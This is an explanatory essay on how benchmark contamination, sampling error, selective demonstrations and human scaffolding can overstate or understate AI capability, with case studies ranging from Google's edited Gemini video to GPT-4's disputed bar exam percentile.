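# Why demonstrations and benchmark scores can mislead about AI capability

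## What is a benchmark score supposed to show?

People judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly by demonstrations and benchmarks. In a demonstration, a system performs a task in front of an audience or a camera. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where surveyors cut a mark into a surface and measured heights from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Companies now use benchmark scores to market new models, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

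Demonstrations and benchmark scores can overstate what a system can do. A company may show only the one attempt in twenty that worked, and a model may score well on questions whose answers were in its training data. They can also understate it, when a broken test or a clumsy set-up hides something the model can do. Most of these problems start with how developers make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

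### How developers train a language model

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build it in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, these adjustments store a great deal of grammar, fact and technique in the weights. They can also store whole passages, especially ones that occur many times. These passages can include leaked test answers, because the training procedure is the same for all text.

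Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers adjust the weights so that the model imitates examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program rates the attempt, and the algorithm makes well-rated behaviour more likely. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning in those fields needs little human labour.

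The companies with the strongest models publish few details of their training data. An exception is Olmo 3, a family of smaller models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then post-training. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) pretrained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Reading that much text day and night at 250 words a minute would take more than 100,000 years, so nobody can find out what is in it by reading it.

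### Items, a grader and a metric

Each item in a benchmark pairs an input, such as a question, with the output the benchmark's makers want. A grader marks the model's output as correct or incorrect. It may compare two numbers, run code against a set of tests, or pass a free-form answer to a person or another model to judge. A metric then combines these results into one figure, usually the percentage of items correct.

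A benchmark score shows how well a model handles new questions only if the model did not train on the benchmark's questions. A program that stored every training question with its answer would score 100% on those questions and fail on new ones. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the usual safeguard. Researchers split their data at random into a training set and a test set, fit the model on the training set alone, and use its accuracy on the test set to estimate its accuracy on new cases of the same kind.

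Bill Highleyman outlined many of the principles of shared testing in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The paper also cites a recent success, the models for which John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a Nobel Prize in 2024. These models far outperformed earlier methods at CASP, a contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories publish them, so no entrant can train on the answers.

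Few benchmarks are that strict. Researchers have usually put test sets online and reused them for years, refining their models after each result. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this as a disguised form of "training on the testing data", because a model tuned to past test results is no longer independent of the test. In image recognition, the harm was modest. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt reports in his essay *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that models which ranked high on ImageNet, the main image benchmark of the 2010s, also ranked high on other datasets, though their percentage scores differed. So even in good conditions, a benchmark was a better guide to how models ranked than to how accurate they would be on other data.

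Test questions are harder to keep out of the training data for language models. Researchers used to split one dataset into a training set and a test set, so they knew which examples were in each. Now developers collect training text from the public web, where benchmark makers also publish their tests and other people copy and discuss them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The company also runs its own web crawler. Developers filter such data, but outsiders cannot inspect a proprietary mix to see how well the filtering worked.

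Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close equivalents in a model's training data. It can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores. Hardt compares the weaker of two models to a student who has crammed harder for the exam. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. That would make the ranking fairer, but the scores would no longer describe the models people use.

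### Four routes to the same answer

School mathematics tests are full of problems like this one. A shop sells pencils in packs of 12. Maria buys 5 packs and gives 17 pencils away. How many does she have left? The answer is 43, and a model can reach it in at least four ways.

The training data may contain an exact duplicate of this problem, along with its solution. A model that has memorized the duplicate can answer "43" without doing any arithmetic, and it may still answer 43 if the 17 is changed to an 18.

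The training data may instead contain a problem about a farmer who fills 5 trays with 12 eggs each and drops 17 of them. This is a semantic duplicate of the test item about Maria's pencils, meaning that it has the same content in different words. A model can reuse its answer for the test item, and a filter that searches for matching text will miss it. Researchers call this soft contamination.

If the data instead contained neither problem but thousands of similar ones, each written in two or three plain sentences and solved by multiplying and then subtracting every number given, a model trained on it would solve the pencil problem and most new problems that the test's makers write to the same pattern. This skill is real but narrow. If a problem also mentions the price of a pack, which has no bearing on the answer, the model may try to use it in the calculation.

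The remaining possibility is that the model's ability carries over to tasks that look nothing like the test, which is what most people have in mind when they read a mathematics score. Such a model can work backwards from 43 pencils to the number of packs, find the mistake in someone else's arithmetic, and handle the same quantities in a shop's stock records.

Memorisation means answering a question by recalling a training example instead of working it out. Generalisation means succeeding on tasks that differ from those in training, and it may be narrow or broad. The two are ends of a range, with the egg trays near one end and the stock records near the other. A single correct answer doesn't indicate where a model falls on this range, and the same model may recall the answers to some items and work out others.

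In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, training on exact duplicates raised accuracy by 16.6 points on the duplicated half but only 2.4 points on the other half, so most of the gain looks like recall.

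MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, gave a different result. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves, including the items the researchers had held back, but stayed at about 28% on a separate set of detective puzzles. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to new items of the same test but not to related tests. The unchanged puzzle score is weak evidence of that limit, since guessing would score about 24% and the model may have been too poor at the puzzles for a small improvement to show. On MBPP, reworded duplicates also raised accuracy on a related programming test by nearly 12 points, so some of the skill transferred.

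### Three conclusions that readers draw

Someone who reads that a model scored 80% on a test of "mathematical reasoning" is likely to draw three conclusions, each stronger than the last.

- **The model can do tasks like these.** Contamination can make this false, while a wrong answer key or a poor scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts) can make a capable model look weak.
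- **The model has the general ability named on the label.** This fails when a test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability that its makers claim to measure.
- **The model will be useful to people who need that ability.** This can fail even when the test is sound, because real work involves vague instructions, missing information and long sequences of steps that test items leave out.

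The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between an AI system's results on tests before release and its usefulness or risk in practice. It attributes part of this gap to contamination and part to old or narrow tests.

A model may not need broad ability to be useful, so the three conclusions may not build on one another. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own work. Developers may be trying to bring every common task into the training data, and if they succeed, a model could be very useful even if its generalisation is largely shallow. The researchers accept the point, but they want developers to state this aim openly. They also doubt that a model that fills in between known examples, even very well, can be said to cope with unfamiliar tasks. This matters most to readers whose own tasks are unusual.

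### The sampling error of a score

Suppose that the training data contained nothing like the test and that the answer key is perfect. The score is still uncertain, because the items are only a few of those that the makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. What a reader wants to know is the model's accuracy on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far a score typically falls from it. For *n* independent items marked right or wrong, and a score of *p*, the standard error is

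√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

A rival model might score 82% on a test of the same size. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The interval around the two-point lead then runs from roughly −3 to +7, so the lead may be due to chance.

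If both models answered the same items, Miller recommends comparing them item by item, which removes the noise from some questions being hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the gap falls to about 1.8 points, but the interval still includes zero. A two-point lead at this score level would need about 1,500 items to be distinguishable from noise, or about 3,000 without the item-by-item comparison. Adding items does not correct for contamination, which pushes a model's score in the same direction however long the test is.

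The simple formula underestimates the standard error when items come in groups. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 items, but they are the same 250 questions repeated in several languages, and a model that fails a question in French will often fail it in German. When Miller recalculated the standard error for an Anthropic model to account for this grouping, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34.

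Some of the noise comes from the model itself. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same test. The difference between two such runs can be larger than the published gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results. Testers can reduce this noise by having the model answer every question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

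## What does an impressive demonstration prove?

An honestly filmed demonstration shows that the system did the task once. Most viewers want to know whether it does such tasks reliably, and they can't judge that without knowing how many times the makers tried. Demonstrations usually show one success and give no count of the failures. A benchmark score, by contrast, is reported with the number of test items, so a reader can work out how far chance might have moved it.

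### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a system succeeds at some task 5% of the time, and that its makers try 50 times and publish the best attempt. Each attempt fails with probability 0.95, so all 50 fail with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The makers can expect two or three successes, so they can even pick the one that looks best on camera. For other success rates and numbers of attempts, the same formula gives these chances of at least one success:

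| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A success is much weaker evidence of capability when the makers choose which attempt to show. Suppose a weak system succeeds at a task 5% of the time and a strong one succeeds 90% of the time. If each gets a single attempt, the strong system is 18 times as likely to succeed, so a success is good evidence that the system is strong. If each gets 50 attempts and the makers show only the best, the strong system is almost certain to produce a success and the weak one has a 92% chance. The strong system is then only about 1.08 times as likely to produce a successful video, so the video barely helps a viewer tell the two apart.

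Cutting between scenes has a similar effect. If a video has six scenes and each works half the time, an unbroken take of all six would succeed once in 64 tries. If the makers instead film each scene until it works and join the good takes, they need about 12 takes in all.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often not quite true. If a system fails at a task for the same reason every time, a fiftieth try adds little. But makers can also change the wording or the task between tries, and each change gives the system a new chance to succeed. People can select results in this way without intending to mislead anyone, as when a researcher plays with a new model for an afternoon and posts the most striking result, or a laboratory tests several variants of a model and submits the best to a leaderboard.

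### Performance and competence

Viewers also overestimate what a demonstration proves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), warned against judging what a machine can do in general from one thing that it did. In a later post on his own site, he wrote that people who hear that an AI system has performed some task credit it with a general competence, and that their estimate is usually "wildly overinflated".

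Brooks, quoted in Cognitive World's *Artificial Intelligence*, says that everyone uses cues from how people do one task to guess how well they would do another. This is reasonable when judging people, since someone who can describe a photograph as "people playing Frisbee in a park" can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a person could eat one. When Brooks used this example in 2017, image-labelling programs could produce the caption but could not answer the questions. Today's chatbots answer them easily, but his reasoning still holds, because a machine with one skill may lack others that usually accompany it in people.

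The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse that a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether it mattered if the questioner knew the answer. Hans got about nine in ten questions right when the questioner knew it, and fewer than one in ten when the questioner didn't. Pfungst worked out that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up, without realising it, when the taps reached the right number. Hans had learned to stop at that movement.

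Von Osten was not cheating, and Hans did give the right answers, but the spectators wrongly assumed that he reached them as a schoolchild would. Watching more correct answers would not have revealed the error, because the questioner would have known the answer each time. Pfungst discovered it by testing Hans with questioners who did not know the answer.

That is still a good way to examine an AI demonstration. Brooks observes that most successful uses of AI have a human in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". That human may be the person the system is helping. So it makes sense to ask what help a system had that the audience could not see.

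### What the audience could not see

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which a person draws pictures, plays games and moves objects on a table while a voice comments in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Google's staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, not voice or video. In one scene the voice seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from hand gestures alone, but Google's write-up for developers shows that the model received pictures of the gestures, a question and a hint that it was a game.

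Google had disclosed some of this. In a note under the video, quoted in KSL's *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good*, the company said it had reduced delays and shortened Gemini's answers. In a write-up published at the same time, the developers explained the still images and typed prompts. They also conceded that the model would not always win the game in which a player hides an object under a cup and shuffles the cups (reprinted in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*). Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" at a conference hosted by Fortune (2023), arguing that the prompts and responses were real.

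Hsiao's defence may be accurate, but it doesn't address why the video impressed people. A model that can name a game from three photographs and a hint is useful, but one that follows a live scene and joins in unprompted is far more useful. The editing made evidence of the first ability look like evidence of the second. Assembly, a trade magazine, reported that the researchers had also edited together successful responses. If so, selecting the successes also made the model look more capable.

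The makers of a demonstration choose the task as well as the footage. In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". The company said in launch material, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, checked the client's listing for one such job, which was visible in Cognition's video of it. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition program on a rented Amazon server. Devin wrote and repaired code instead. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, Brown complained that Devin had not done the advertised task and that it had made the errors it fixed.

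Cognition could pick any job on the site and decide for itself what counted as finishing it. When other people picked the jobs, the picture changed. Researchers at the company Answer.AI gave Devin 20 tasks in a trial published in January 2025, and it completed three, as ITPro reported. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval around that 15% runs from about 5% to 36%. Still, it came with a denominator, which the launch video did not. (The figure describes an early version of Devin and says nothing about coding agents today.)

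In October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots mingled with guests at a showcase near Los Angeles, and many guests called them a highlight. The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024) cites people familiar with the matter, who said that Tesla employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions but that the robots walked without external control. Guests could not tell which parts of the performance were autonomous, and holding a conversation looks like a bigger achievement than walking.

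Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had not advertised the use of remote control at the event. A guest who asked might have found out, since a voice from at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human". When Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted a video of Optimus practising martial arts in October 2025, he described the movements as "AI, not tele-operated". Viewers have to take that on trust, because a robot under remote control and a robot acting alone can look identical on film.

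### Borrowed parts and human scaffolding

Two software projects from early 2026 are harder to judge, because both produced something substantial. In January Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). But he also described the part that draws web pages as written from scratch, with its own engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Readers of the published code soon objected. A forum commenter, nindalf, listed existing libraries in it, including two from Servo, an open-source browser engine written by people, and complained that the code would not compile.

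Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, described the project to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, and nobody steered them during a run. Lin had never told them how much of the browser to write themselves. They adopted a library, Taffy, to handle some kinds of page layout, and one agent added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while others were still writing the project's own. JavaScript was turned off at the time of the interview. Lin also let agents commit code with small errors because he expected others to fix them soon, which may explain why people who downloaded the code at a given moment could not build it. Lin said that Cursor never meant the browser to be a product and that it was a convenient project for research on coordinating agents.

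On 23 January Willison published an account of watching the browser load GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably. The agents had therefore made something that worked, and the remaining dispute was whether they had written it "from scratch". Within days an annoyed critic supplied better evidence on that point than Cursor had. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes how this critic spent three days directing a single agent, which wrote a basic browser in 20,000 lines of Rust. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's demonstration had overstated how much its agents wrote, but a smaller version of the claim turned out to be true.

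Readers can learn much more from a demonstration when its maker lists the help the AI received, as Anthropic's compiler shows. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one. They worked for two weeks without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. Carlini did not write the compiler, but he says he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track, and that he built a system to stop them when they began breaking old features.

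The agents also relied on GCC, the standard free compiler. Linux on ordinary PCs starts in an old 16-bit mode. The code Claude's compiler produced for that stage was too large, so the compiler hands the stage to GCC. "Claude simply cheats here," Carlini writes. The compiler in the demonstration video also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program.

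GCC helped most during development. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini wrote a test program that compiled most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If Linux then ran, the fault lay outside that selection. If it crashed, the agents could narrow the search. This worked very well, but only because a correct compiler already existed for comparison, which a team building something new would not have.

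The source code of several good compilers is also public, so the model's training data from the web probably included some of it, and working offline did not remove what the model had learned. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison concluded from the review, among other things, that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI. That seems fair. The project is strong evidence that agents could rebuild a well-understood kind of program, given excellent tests, but weaker evidence that they could design a new kind.

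InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) was able to include the qualification in its headline because Carlini had published the details himself. With Gemini and Devin, outsiders brought the important details to public attention.

### Solved, or looked up?

Memorisation is also a problem for claims of discovery, because it is hard to establish that nobody already knew the answer. If nobody did, the model cannot have recalled it from its training data, so a real discovery ought to be the best possible demonstration.

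Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand mathematical problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as "open" if he did not know of a paper that solved it, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, agreed that the model had found only existing solutions, but argued that finding them was valuable.

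Bubeck had a point, because old results can sit for decades in obscure journals, under different terminology or in another language, and finding them takes some understanding of the mathematics. But finding a proof is a different ability from inventing one, and Weil's post had credited GPT-5 with inventing proofs when it had found existing ones.

The argument over Anthropic's enzymes is less settled. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, but thought it likelier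 that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. CNN covered the dispute in October 2026 in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

Anthropic's answer appeared in September in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The company said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents through the training data or through colleagues reading the chats. The answer does not settle how much direction people gave the agents, which was Mestre's main suspicion. Coincidence is also possible, because the DNA databases are available to everyone, and two groups that search them with similar ideas may well find the same thing.

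Neither side disputes that the enzyme system is in the DNA, though as of early October nobody knew what it did. They disagree about credit and about how autonomously the AI worked. As with Clever Hans, people can misjudge where a correct answer came from. A complete record of the prompts would do more to resolve the disagreement than further statements from either side.

### Answers that did not exist to be memorised

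Seven months after the Erdős embarrassment, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a real open problem of Erdős's, the unit distance conjecture. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

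One of the manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The interesting zeros all lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. In 199 pages, the model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. There was no existing proof to copy, but the model did build on earlier work. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting primes, and presents its main contribution as making two known methods compatible.

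In these results, the model probably used recall much as mathematicians do. It had learned an enormous amount of mathematics from its training data, and it combined what it had learned into arguments that nobody had made. The proofs show that language models can do more than retrieve stored answers, but not how far they can depart from the techniques they were trained on.

Another result from the same week is also hard for the retrieval theory to explain, but for a different reason. In the 3SUM problem, a computer receives a list of *n* numbers and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero. Simple methods take about *n*² steps, and for decades nobody did substantially better. Computer scientists came to assume that no method could achieve an exponent below 2, and they built many other results on that assumption. They made a similar assumption, with an exponent of 3, about all-pairs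 shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams on 5 October 2026, refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The practical gains are tiny, but a system that merely repeated the consensus in its training data would have answered that such algorithms do not exist.

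Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the interesting zeros lie on the centre line of the strip. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. No readable version exists yet. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to generate one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

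A forgotten paper may already contain the answer to an obscure problem, and that may yet turn out to be true of a few of OpenAI's 372 problems. But nobody could have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft without AI, but he had shared it only with other mathematicians, who are still working through it.

Alpöge's proof establishes what an expert and a model could do together. In his account, summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Most of OpenAI's October results involved much less help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that they came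 from a single prompt to a single agent, although OpenAI has said that the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure.

### Possibility and reliability

Viewers of the Gemini video had to trust Google about how it made the video, but readers of a Lean proof don't have to trust anyone at Anthropic, because Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the earlier steps. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. Within a day of Alpöge's announcement, independent mathematicians had run the proof through several proof-checkers, and all of them accepted it, so the proof could be wrong only if every one of those programs had an unnoticed bug.

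Discarding failed attempts can't make an invalid proof pass such a check. If a model fails 999 times and then writes a valid proof, the theorem is as true as if the model had succeeded on its first try. A checkable proof therefore settles whether a model can prove the theorem at all. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. This is easy for the zeta result, since the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library.

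Errors can go unnoticed in results that lack a complete formal proof. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of OpenAI's October results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in one of them. The other two depended on that paper's construction. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

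Judging the model's reliability also requires counting its failures. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Published results cover 372 of them, or about 9%, and full solutions alone cover about 6%. That rate is remarkable for open research problems, many of which specialists had failed to solve for decades, but it also means the model would probably fail on another problem of the same kind.

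In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026) noted at the time that there was no information about how many problems the company had tried and failed to solve. A mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) repeated a rumour in *OpenAI, updated* that the company had tried around 500 problems, but said he didn't know how good his source was. If the rumour was right, the success rate was about 2%. A low success rate would not make the ten proofs less valid, but readers could not have worked out the rate from those proofs alone.

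The October release included the number of problems but little about the method, and only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate, and concluded that nobody could tell whether the ability extended beyond mathematics. He was wrong about the failure rate, since the figure of 4,000 gives readers at least a rough one. But his complaint about the procedure is fair, and so is his doubt about other fields, which is Brooks's warning applied to a much more impressive performance. Williams also suggests, after the Riemann proof, that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

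An outsider can keep a developer from selecting favorable problems by setting them in advance. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a research-level challenge that leading mathematicians had written, and published its attempts as *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but OpenAI did not choose them, and readers knew from the start how many there were. Unpublished tests such as FrontierMath rely on the same principle.

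A low success rate matters less when answers are easy to check. If a system succeeds 5% of the time, someone who runs it 50 times with a proof-checker has about a 92% chance of getting at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. Repeated attempts made the selected demonstration misleading, but here they help the user. If no program can check the answers, the user will have to find the good ones by hand among 50 answers, of which 47 or 48 are probably wrong.

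## What does a human exam measure when a machine sits it?

An exam written for people avoids the main weakness of a demonstration, because outsiders choose the questions and failures count towards the mark. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it promoted the model with results from professional and academic exams. These results seemed easy to interpret because many people have a rough idea of what it takes to pass a bar exam, whereas almost nobody outside the field knows what a score on the MuSR benchmark means.

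An exam mark matters only for the conclusions people can draw from it. In No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, an assessment specialist points out that examiners will disqualify a candidate who sees the exam paper the night before, however high the mark. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for a similar reason. They wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, so they needed grounds for believing that a score reflected the trait.

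Those grounds depend on who takes the test. A bar exam checks whether candidates know legal rules and can apply them to short written cases. It doesn't check whether they can calm a frightened client or notice that a document is missing. Licensing boards can leave such skills out because people who pass have usually spent years in law school and a lifetime dealing with other people, so they tend to have those skills too. Brooks's warning about demonstrations also applies here, because a language model learned the law from text and may have the knowledge without the skills.

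### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Many US states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple-choice questions and half written work. Most of these states set the pass mark at 270. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. OpenAI also said that this score was around the top 10% of test takers, and the press and legal scholars widely repeated the claim.

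Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to find out where the percentile came from. Martínez (2024) explains in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that OpenAI cited no source for it, and that the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The best clue was a footnote in which the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam mentioned a chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. On its February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

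Most people who sit the exam in February do so because they failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. GPT-4's percentile fell as Martínez moved to stronger comparison groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | 86th | about 48th |
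| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | about 45th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve, took its average from official figures and inferred the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate. The bottom row then follows from the one above it. Out of 100 first-timers, GPT-4 outscored about 62, but roughly 30 of those 62 failed. That leaves 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which doesn't fit its other figures as well.)

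The claim that GPT-4 scored in "the top 10% of test takers" was roughly true of a group made up mostly of people retaking an exam they had failed. Among people who qualified as lawyers, it scored slightly below the median, though many readers would have taken the claim to mean that it outperformed nine lawyers in ten. Martínez concedes that even the comparison with qualified lawyers has limited meaning, because candidates gain nothing professionally by scoring far above the pass mark.

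Martínez also checked the score. He ran the multiple-choice questions 50 times and got 75.6% right on average, against 75.7% in the original research. He had less confidence in the marks for the written half. The graders were lawyers who had no training in marking the bar exam and used no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with "good" answers from Maryland whose marks were unknown. If the true written score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half. The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. They had asked independent lawyers to grade some answers blind, and those lawyers gave equal or higher marks. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed, since the written marks would have to be very wrong to erase a margin of 28 points.

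GPT-4's rank also depended on how the tester asked the questions. It got 70.9% of the multiple-choice items right when given only the instruction "Please answer the following question", and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. That improvement moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this half of the exam, among people who had passed.

### Old questions and new ones

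Martínez mostly disputed GPT-4's rank among the candidates, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to using the exam at all. In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written soon after the launch, they raised two problems, the first being contamination.

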